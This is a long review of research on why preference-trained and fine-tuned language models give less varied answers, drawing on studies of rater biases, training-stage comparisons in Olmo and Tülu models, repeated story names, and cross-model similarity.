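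Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness score. They measured each answer's typicality as the average log-probability per token that a base model gave it. They then estimated α, the weight of the difference in typicality in predicting which answer got the higher helpfulness score. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At 0.57, an answer whose tokens are typically twice as probable as the other answer's gets the higher helpfulness score about 60% of the time.

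They also express the effect as a difference of 17 to 19 percentage points. With Llama, an answer wins about 41% of the time when the gap in typicality is one standard deviation against it, and about 59% when the gap is equally large in its favor. As a check, they repeated the analysis on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting statistically for correctness, and got slightly lower weights of 0.46 and 0.49.

Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and length. A clear answer may be both easier for a base model to predict and more helpful, in which case raters are rewarding clarity rather than predictability. The regressions adjust for correctness but not for length. Length is a particular concern because raters often like longer answers, and average log-probability tends to rise with length as later tokens have more context.

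Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* They fine-tuned a chat model on human-written answers and scored any text by how much the fine-tuning raised its probability. The score ranked the human answer above the chat model's own in nearly every pair, but on three preference datasets it agreed only weakly with raters' choices. When they compared only answers of similar length, the agreement fell to chance or reversed. Length alone can therefore make a score built from probabilities appear to track preferences. The result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because the score measures resemblance to human writing, which isn't the same as typicality.

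Raters' preference for familiar text may not be a preference for human-like text. In an experiment in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred it in 60.4%. They answered both questions on the same screen, so one judgment may have influenced the other. Raters may be familiar with polished explanatory prose, which is not how people usually answer each other online.

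Zhang and colleagues extended their test to four more preference datasets, using five smaller base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability 54 to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result, because most of these datasets don't rate correctness separately, so raters may have preferred the correct answer. GPT-4 also labeled one of the four, UltraFeedback, and another mixes human and model labels. The bias was stronger with larger base models, but this is hard to interpret because larger models are probably better at recognizing both familiar text and good text.

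Even if raters do favor familiar responses, the way developers collect labels might be the cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes several ways labels go wrong. Raters with no opinion give a rating anyway because the task requires one, and raters in a hurry rely on superficial features. If these raters mostly choose the more familiar response, adding an "unsure" button and giving them more time would remove part of the bias.

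### Experts, crowds and odd phrases

Raters may also be right to distrust unusual wording when a model wrote it. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to closely read short passages of fiction, some from the *New Yorker* and some by language models. In 8,618 annotations, the writers judged whether each marked expression was novel, made sense by itself and fit its context. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. For the quarter of expressions whose word sequences were rarest in the models' training data, about 91% of annotations did not count the expression as creative.

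In passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer wording was less likely to fit its context. There was no such link in the human passages. One unusual expression that the writers marked as not fitting was GPT-5's phrase about blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

This matters for HelpSteer because models wrote all its answers. If rare wording is often bad wording there too, a rater who picks the more predictable answer may just be avoiding a bad phrase. A test that controls only for correctness would count that choice as typicality bias.

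Saakyan and colleagues then compared the tastes of experts and crowds. They had GPT-5 count novel expressions and ill-fitting ones in pairs of passages that people had already judged. In one dataset, three expert writers chose between two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a model. In the other, visitors to LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, chose between texts by two models. A one-unit advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of winning by 1.88 among the experts and by 1.24 among the crowd, though the crowd effect narrowly missed statistical significance. A one-unit excess of ill-fitting expressions multiplied the odds by 0.77 among the crowd and had no detectable effect among the experts.

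So experts appear to reward novelty more than crowds do, and to punish ill-fitting phrases less. The comparison is shaky, though, because the two groups read different texts. In the expert dataset, novelty might just indicate that a human wrote the passage, and experts could prefer human passages for other reasons. The difference between the two novelty effects is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. GPT-5 was also much worse at finding ill-fitting phrases than novel ones, which may be why experts seemed indifferent to the ill-fitting ones.

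If anything, the crowd raters leaned toward novelty. This is compatible with typicality bias because typicality is an average over every token, while the novelty score counts particular phrases. So a page of plain sentences with one fresh image can score well on both.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division with a different method. They used 101 readers' judgments of 1,471 stories to train a separate model for each reader, which predicted that reader's choices from 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. The mostly lay group gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in sentiment. Here too, experts and lay readers judged different collections of stories. The direction of the difference is at least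 consistent with *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), in which readers with and without advanced training in writing gave opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted AI prose.

The crowd's taste isn't necessarily wrong. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people request from chatbots, found that users often want repetitive, generic stories, and notes that predictability need not be a fault in genres such as erotica. A company that trains on crowd votes may serve these users well but novelists badly.

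The reward model may capture even less about taste than the votes do. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces a test set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models picked the text that people preferred only 52.7% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. On pairs like these, preference training would mostly amplify the reward model's errors.

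### Choosing from the middle

Typicality bias concerns what raters have read over a lifetime, but the other options on the screen can also influence a choice. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) arranged posters on a scale from sparse (−3) to busy (+3) and showed 50 people sets of eight at once. High-variance sets covered the whole scale, while low-variance sets stayed between −1 and +1. Asked which design they liked most, participants picked one of two designated central posters on 56% of high-variance trials and 34% of low-variance trials, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Those who chose a central poster gave much the same reasons as everyone else, mostly that it was more attractive or more creative.

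Chen and Jiao conclude that greater variety in a set pushes people toward its center. The 34% figure for low-variance sets doesn't support this well, because each of those sets contained four posters at the central position and the figure includes choices of only two. If participants chose evenly among the four, the center received 68% of choices in those sets, more than in the varied ones.

The 56% is more solid, but it has other possible explanations. Chen and Jiao mention two, a dislike of extremes and a tendency to compromise between competing qualities. Posters of middling complexity may also look better. Showing the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another would separate these explanations, but in this experiment the central posters were central every time. The posters were also handmade, and the participants were all between 18 and 35.

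If the effect is real, it would apply to preference data from raters who see several answers together, as InstructGPT's contractors did. An answer could then win partly because it appeared beside a sparser one and a busier one. The reward model scores each answer separately, so it would score that answer as if it were better in itself. Comparing only two answers at a time would avoid this problem, because a pair has no middle option. The experiment also suggests that offering people more variety may not lead them to choose more variety.

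### Preferences that no option expresses

Raters can only reward answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, raters can pick the best of them, but their choices can't reveal a preference for a religious answer, so no training algorithm can recover that preference from the data.

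To see how often this happens, the team surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, each with four answers. One was a Llama model's default answer, and the researchers selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. The team also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to classify their answers.

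People's choices varied widely in every country. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people had scores at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. People's scores are more spread out than the models' partly because a person's score on each dimension rests on about seven choices, which leaves a lot of random variation, while each model's score averages over all the prompts. But chance doesn't explain why the models are in the same corner.

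Developers usually generate candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times. At a temperature of 1, only 15% of sets of four independent answers included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that reflected survival values. Lower temperatures made no consistent difference. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, about one answer in 25 would be traditional, and a developer would need about 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of getting one.

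Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead had the model write all four answers in one response, instructing it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value. So the models could write these answers but didn't by default.

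The team then tested whether the candidates affected what a model could learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset built for diversity, had GPT-4o choose the candidate answer closest to a given value, and fine-tuned models on those choices. GPT-4o then judged whether the fine-tuned model's answers or the original model's were closer to that value. Models trained on independently sampled candidates did little better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on negatively correlated candidates from a single model won around 70 to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and graded the results, the experiment shows that contrasting candidates make a preference learnable, but not that people would be happier with the resulting models.

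The team used the method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of a conversation, raters chose among three deliberately different answers and one default. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can observe a split such as 60–40 directly instead of inferring it from single votes.

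Raters in this dataset don't appear to reward flattery much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in the English part of the dataset, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, with no difference in the rest.

Community Alignment is about values, but missing options are equally a problem for style. A rater who would love "time is a thief" has to choose a river metaphor if all four candidates compare time to a river. Instructing a model to vary values won't necessarily vary its metaphors, and the poster experiment suggests that some raters might choose the middle option even when the options are varied. Over repeated rounds of training, a model with a narrow range also generates narrow candidates for the next dataset, so a loss of variety can persist even if raters have no bias.

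### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace models' habit of reusing the same words in stories back to training data. They generated 20,000 stories by giving four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times each. Another model extracted the characters' names, professions and settings, and a statistical procedure picked out a small core of the most common words. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5% and "Elara" in 13.1%.

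They then looked for the words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. These are some of the rates per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Web fiction in pretraining | Fiction in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
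| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, 3,053 contain at least one of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% of stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The words are rare in published writing and more concentrated in the data developers use to improve a model's answers, which links them to preference training.

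Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, describe this as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. That claim is too strong. The case is good for "Elara", which is almost absent from novels and fairly common in post-training fiction. It is weaker for "lighthouse", the most frequent of the 11 words in the generated stories, which is only about twice as common in post-training fiction as in novels. "Keeper" is less common in post-training fiction than in ordinary web fiction.

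The count also leaves out half of the DPO data, because Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred answers. If Elara is just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs don't train the model to favor the name. Even if it is more common in the preferred stories, that doesn't necessarily reflect human taste. In the pairs that Ettinger and colleagues built, the preferred answer came from the stronger of two models, so Elara may appear there only because that model already tended to use the name.

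Hamilton and Mimno say that the frequency of the 11 words in training data can't explain their dominance. They suggest that alignment may teach models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, which would leave the safest material. A more mundane explanation is that many of those stories answer requests for fan fiction, which uses existing characters. A bare "Write a story" resembles only a small part of the data, and the 11 words are concentrated in the more generic fiction. Their share of answers to bare requests could therefore be much higher than the overall 3.9%, which would mean that training amplified them less than it seems.

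A single shared source also doesn't explain the differences between models well. "Elias" came mostly from Gemini, "Mara" from GPT and "Elara" from Olmo, while Claude rarely used any of the three but wrote about lighthouses more than the others did. Mozo Quesada and colleagues likewise found, across 20 models and four languages, that the most common names depend on the model and the language. In *The Ghost Couple* (2026), Gemini named a character Aris Thorne 93% of the time, and GPT chose Elara Voss 23% of the time. The same study found such names all over the web, for example in fake customer testimonials, so later models could learn them without preference training.

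The training data for three of the four models in the lighthouse study are secret, so the claim that they share Olmo's preference data is a guess. Researchers could test the cause directly in Olmo 3 by repeating its post-training without the 3,053 stories, or with the names changed, and counting how many lighthouse keepers are still called Elias.

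## Experiments that follow a model through its training stages

To find out which stage of post-training makes a model repetitive, researchers can save a copy of the model after each stage and compare how much the copies' answers vary. In the largest experiment of this kind, most of the variety disappeared during SFT, before the model had learned from any comparison between answers. Preference training usually reduces variety further, but how much depends on the model and on what the researchers measure. The effects of the two stages are hard to separate, because the example answers in SFT often come from models that have already had preference training.

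### A mistaken diagnosis

The early case against RLHF relied on text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions without using RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as janus, described the model's strange behavior. When janus asked "are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while an older base model called davinci spread its answers fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers turned into nonsense before they became varied. Even when janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model often returned to the same ending.

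The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, changed the title and added a correction admitting that the belief had become an unquestioned assumption. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a later post from Conjecture, the company where janus had done the work. Janus was therefore wrong about the algorithm, but raters' tastes can also influence a model that learns by imitation, as in SFT, when the samples it imitates are chosen for their high ratings.

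The Conjecture post also tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and it did not settle on 97. The base model's answers to four random-number prompts were not consistently more varied than those of the trained models. A commenter objected that text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poems than text-davinci-002, and suggested that the post had measured the wrong thing. The post measured the spread of the next token, but stories can differ at every token and still all end in a wedding party. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) supports the distinction. In a controlled series of models, SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of finished outputs.

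### SFT compared with RLHF

A proper comparison needs models that differ only in their training stage. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts. For SFT they used about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons by human raters and applied RLHF with β at 0.05. To measure variety, they drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and compared them by distinct n-grams, embedding distance and logical contradiction.

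GPT-4, used in place of human raters, judged that RLHF improved the summaries. The improvement extended to news articles, although the models had trained only on Reddit posts. But RLHF also substantially reduced the variety of outputs for the same input. On some measures, even outputs for different inputs became more alike, which suggests that the model had learned a style that it used regardless of the subject.

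This is the clearest evidence that preference training can narrow a model by itself. The summaries in the SFT data came with the Reddit posts, and people made the comparisons, so neither came from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also studied models that follow general instructions, but those results are harder to interpret because the SFT answers came from text-davinci-003, so the SFT model was imitating an RLHF model. The experiment also can't show how much variety SFT had already removed, because it measures variety only after SFT. Losing variety across sixteen summaries of the same Reddit post may not matter to a reader who wants only one.

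### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues included the base model. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 because its developers had published a copy from every training stage. They ran 13 copies on 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing, usually with 500 prompts per task. For each prompt, they took 16 answers and calculated the average embedding distance between them.

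The copies follow three routes from the same base model:

- **Think** is a model that reasons before it answers. Its SFT data contain about 2.3 million examples by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- **Instruct** answers at once. Its developers took the Think model as it stood after SFT and fine-tuned it again, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then has its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
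- **RL-Zero** is a group of six models that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

The table gives the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
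| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |
| Algebra | −63 | +5 | +1 | −10 | −42 | −9 |

On average, the finished Think model kept 38% of the base model's variety and the finished Instruct model 34%. The RL-Zero models kept 93%.

DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that Think had left after SFT, but more than a third of what Instruct had left. Both DPO stages drew on the same pool of prompts, although the Instruct data also included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the state of each model when DPO began. Think had only 38% of the base model's variety left after SFT, while Instruct had 62%. An earlier stage has more variety to remove, so the share of the loss that each stage appears to cause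 depends partly on the order of training. No model in the study went straight from the base model to DPO, so nobody knows how much variety DPO would have removed if it had come first.

The −38 for Instruct is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first round, which it shares with Think, cut variety to 38% of the base level, and the second brought it back up to 62%. So fine-tuning on example answers can also make a model more varied. Karouzos and colleagues credit the second round's wider range of sources, and advise developers who value variety not to take example answers from only one or two models. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the number of sources on its own. The second round also dropped the reasoning text and added new kinds of task, such as calling external functions.

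The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model much. It is weak evidence about RLHF because five of the six models were rewarded for mathematics, code or following checkable instructions. The RL-Zero models also changed less than Think in other ways. They solved 50 to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a model judge rated their stories about as highly as the base model's. The average also conceals larger losses on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, where three of the six models lost roughly half of the base model's variety.

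### Better stories of fewer kinds

The base model's answers varied most on story prompts. By the Vendi score, 16 of its answers to a story prompt were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Most of that drop came during SFT, after which Think scored 2.9 and Instruct 3.2.

The model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. It also preferred the SFT copies' stories to the base model's, in 97% of comparisons for Think and 93% for Instruct. Because the rates were already so high after SFT, comparisons with the base model can hardly show whether DPO made the stories any better, so a developer can't use them to judge whether the further loss of variety was worthwhile.

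The base model's 6.9 probably includes some writing that nobody would want, because Karouzos and colleagues did not filter the stories for quality and a base model may stray from the request. Its wording was also very repetitive. Its stories scored 0.23 on a 0-to-1 measure of distinct n-grams, compared with about 0.80 for the finished models. So the loss of good stories is probably smaller than the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 suggests.

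On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall in variety remained for prompts with strict formatting instructions, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another. For school mathematics, even the base model's correct answers amounted to only 1.7 distinct solutions, so there was little variety to lose.

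Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike because it reasons before it replies. They made it answer at once by inserting an empty reasoning section. The average distance between summaries of the same Reddit post doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This contradicts their conclusion that the change restored no variety on any task. The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety may consist largely of failures. On most other tasks, variety changed little.

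Temperature doesn't explain the losses either. Karouzos and colleagues ran every copy at 0.6. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, but the lower setting reduced its variety by only 11%.

### Rivers, thieves and sandwiches

The large loss of variety at SFT could come from SFT itself or from something the base model had already learned. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn a tendency toward similar outputs in pretraining and that SFT only brings it out.

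They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, in two sizes each, after every stage of post-training. Answers to the same prompt were already very similar after SFT. In the published samples, all four models compare time to a river when given the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" after SFT, and they still do after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

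Fortier and colleagues call the additional effect of the later stages modest, which is fair for Olmo 3 but not for Tülu 3. In the smaller Tülu model, DPO raised the average embedding similarity between answers from 0.706 to 0.802, shrinking the average distance between them by about a third. The distance shrank by nearly the same proportion in the larger Tülu model and by 13 to 15% in the two Olmo models. The prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT mostly still had the most uniform answers at the end, so DPO seems to have strengthened existing tendencies more than it created new ones.

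To find where the habits came from, the team fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on their own small dataset. It contained 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that showed the model what form an answer should take. None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used the images the team expected for those topics. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of the five topics. It still repeated certain images, most often comparing time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the metaphors.

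Next, they added one metaphor for each topic and repeated the training from the beginning. When the added metaphor used the favorite image, that image rose to 48 to 92% of outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image (the thief, for time), that image reached only 1 to 12%.

Implausible metaphors had no effect. One of them began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". That example appeared in every pass through the data, but the model never compared time to a sandwich when asked for a metaphor, and 48% of its answers were about a river.

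When Fortier and colleagues next put five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor into the training set, the model learned to use it, even though seven copies make up less than 1% of the examples. This undermines their claim that SFT can only amplify this kind of sameness, not introduce it. No developer would deliberately include thousands of sandwich metaphors in a set of two million examples, but if one or two models write all the answers, the images those models use most could easily recur that often. The experiment shows that a base model's existing tendencies can outweigh a single odd example, but a large and repetitive SFT set might still overcome them.

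The team also got uniform answers from base models without fine-tuning them. When a prompt introduced a metaphor about time and left it unfinished, the continuations were varied and often messy, with images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the same prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

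One interpretation is that a base model can continue many kinds of document, including a cheerful assistant's reply. The prompt leads the model to write that kind of document for one answer, while SFT leads it to do so for every answer. Some of the variety lost at SFT would then be variety between kinds of document, such as worksheets, poems and forum posts. The metaphors within assistant replies may not have varied much even before SFT.

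One objection is that base models are now trained on a great deal of chatbot output. Chatbots begin with phrases like "Sure! Happy to help.", so a base model that continues from that phrase with a river may be imitating preference-trained models. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to become uniform.

But imitation of chatbots is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Given a plain list of well-known metaphors, with no assistant's greeting, the Llama 3.1 base model chose the river 82% of the time and the thief 17%. With less conventional examples, the river fell to 27% and the thief to 2%, and the remaining answers used 26 different images. The model could produce many metaphors, but it mostly gave conventional ones when the examples were conventional.

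### Whose answers SFT imitates

A model that imitates another model's answers also picks up any effects preference training had on them. In the experiments above, preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 learned partly from GPT models that had been through RLHF, and the instruction-following models in the study by Kirk and colleagues learned from text-davinci-003. Even Fortier and colleagues had Claude write the metaphors for their training sets, and used a reward model to choose which copy of each fine-tuned model to keep.

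It is reasonable to infer that some of the loss at SFT comes indirectly from other companies' earlier preference training, but none of these experiments measured how varied the source models' answers were before or after that training.

The loss of variety could also come from having few sources, even if preference training played no part. If two novelists wrote all 2.3 million example answers, a model that imitated them would probably become less varied too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to fine-tune the same base model separately on three sets of answers to the same prompts. One set would come from many different people, one from a chatbot, and one from the same chatbot before preference training. If the chatbot's later answers narrowed the new model much more than its earlier ones, preference training would be partly responsible for the loss of variety at SFT.

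### Theme, emotion and voice

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at stories sentence by sentence, because the average distance between whole answers can't show what makes fiction feel flat. They collected 3,023 stories from the *New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, between 40 and 90% of the way through, and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue it. Each version wrote five continuations, which the team compared with the original text.

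For theme, they measured how far the meaning moves from each sentence to the next, and then how uneven those steps are. A story that stays with one subject and then jumps to another scores high, while one that moves on by equal steps scores low. For style, they used embeddings designed to capture how a text sounds regardless of its subject. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Measure | Human authors | Base | SFT | DPO and later |
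|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic steps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Variation in style among continuations of one opening (base = 1) | n/a | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 |

The final model's sentences move slightly farther on average than the human authors' do, but the model loses the contrast between small and large steps.

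The emotional changes are larger. A classifier labeled about 20% of the human authors' sentences as conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Surprise and curiosity together made up 21% of the human authors' sentences, 33% of the base model's and 13% of the final model's, while neutral sentences made up 29%, 13% and 45%, respectively. So the base model was more melodramatic than the human authors, and post-training made its stories calmer than theirs. Sadness and warmth changed much less after SFT.

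The final model also wrote in much the same way whatever kind of story it was continuing. In the human text, conflict, surprise and curiosity accounted for 41% of sentences in the *New Yorker*, 26% in the workshop stories and 23% on StoryStar. In the final model's continuations, their shares in the three groups were within about three percentage points of each other. The differences in style between the groups also almost vanished, and the shared style was closer to the workshop and StoryStar stories than to the *New Yorker*. This is probably the most direct measurement so far of what people mean when they call a model's fiction bland, although Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they found the continuations bland.

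Li and colleagues found that variation in style among continuations of the same opening fell by only 17% at SFT and then by more than half at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues found nearly the reverse for stories, with a fall of about half at SFT and a small one at DPO. The difference may come from model size or from the task, since half of an existing story limits what the rest can be about and a short prompt does not. It may also come from the measures, because Karouzos and colleagues used embeddings of meaning and Li and colleagues used embeddings of style. Possibly SFT mostly narrows what a model writes about and preference training mostly narrows the voice in which it writes, but no one has tested that on the same set of stories.

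In *Narrative Flattening*, the change from base to SFT mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt, because the base model received only the opening of a story, while the later versions received it inside a chat request with an instruction to continue. The step from SFT to DPO, where the large fall in stylistic variation occurs, doesn't have this problem.

### More usable answers, more alike

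Shypula and colleagues found that preference training increased variety when they counted only good answers. They compared Llama and Tülu models on 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task, and on 100 story prompts.

For programming, any program that ran without errors and returned a result counted as good. Preference-trained models produced more distinct working programs than SFT models did, but only because more of their programs worked. Their working programs were more repetitive than those from the SFT models.

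For stories, the model judge gave each one a quality score *q* between 0 and 1, and each pair a similarity score *s*. The contribution of a pair to effective variety is

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times (1 - s)$$

Suppose an SFT model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4. A typical pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.15, to the score. If preference training raises quality to 0.8 and similarity to 0.6, a pair contributes 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.256. The score rises by about 70% even though the stories are a third less varied.

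The real results follow the same pattern. Without the adjustment for quality, the judge rated preference-trained stories as more alike than SFT stories, by 2.4 standard deviations of the differences between models and prompts. With the adjustment, the preference-trained stories were more diverse, by 1.5 standard deviations. The conclusion depends heavily on the judge's quality ratings, which enter the calculation twice for every pair.

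So Shypula and colleagues' results are consistent with the studies that found narrowing. Their unadjusted scores for stories show narrowing at both stages, falling 2.6 standard deviations from the base model to SFT and a further 2.4 from SFT to preference training. These figures can't simply be added together or read as percentages of a total, but they suggest that preference training causes much of the narrowing in Llama and Tülu models.

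### How much of the loss belongs to preference training

In Olmo 3, direct preference optimization (DPO) accounts for about 6% of the variety of meaning that the Think model lost during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For the Instruct model, DPO accounts for about 35% of the loss over all of post-training. For stories alone, the shares are roughly 10% for Think and 15% for Instruct. In the larger Olmo model, DPO and the reinforcement learning after it account for about 70% of the loss in stylistic variation among continuations of the same opening.

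The Olmo figures may not apply to a company that relies on human raters, because most of Olmo 3's preference pairs match a strong model's answer with a weak one's. Preference training had a larger effect on meaning in Tülu 3 than in the Olmo models that Fortier and colleagues tested. RLHF still caused a substantial loss of diversity in the summaries that Kirk and colleagues studied, where people wrote the example answers and made the comparisons.

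There is good evidence that preference training makes models less varied, but also that it often isn't the main cause of lost variety in meaning. SFT has usually removed much of that variety already, though some of it may have been variety between kinds of document that no user asked for. The evidence that preference training is responsible is stronger for style, but it comes mainly from one family of models. Preference training's total effect could be considerably larger than the direct figures suggest, depending on how much narrowing passes from one company's chatbot into another company's SFT data. No one has measured how much does.

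## Comparisons of finished models and of people who write with them

Finished chatbots from different companies often give much the same answer to the same request, and people who write with a chatbot produce work that is slightly more alike. The best-known measurements exaggerate how similar the models are, but a count of one-word answers suggests that models do agree with each other more than people do. These comparisons can't show how much of the similarity comes from preference training, because nearly every finished chatbot has had it. One experiment with writers comes closer to isolating its effect, because some participants used a base model.

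### The Artificial Hivemind

Most later work responds to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with real requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used another model to pick out the 26,070 that allow many good answers. More than half asked for some kind of creative writing, and 15% asked for brainstorming. The researchers then chose 100 of these prompts and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They describe 25 of those models in detail.

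To measure repetition, they calculated the average embedding similarity among a model's 50 answers to a prompt. It was above 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt pairs, whereas answers to unrelated prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. The temperature was 1.0, so the models had room to vary. The team also tried min-p sampling, which excludes tokens far less likely than the top candidate and so allows a temperature of 2.0 without producing nonsense. Extreme repetition became less common, but average similarity was still above 0.8 for 61% of pairs.

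Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and it was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies on different continents. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both models used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

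In another test, the team pooled all 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to a prompt and found the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer.

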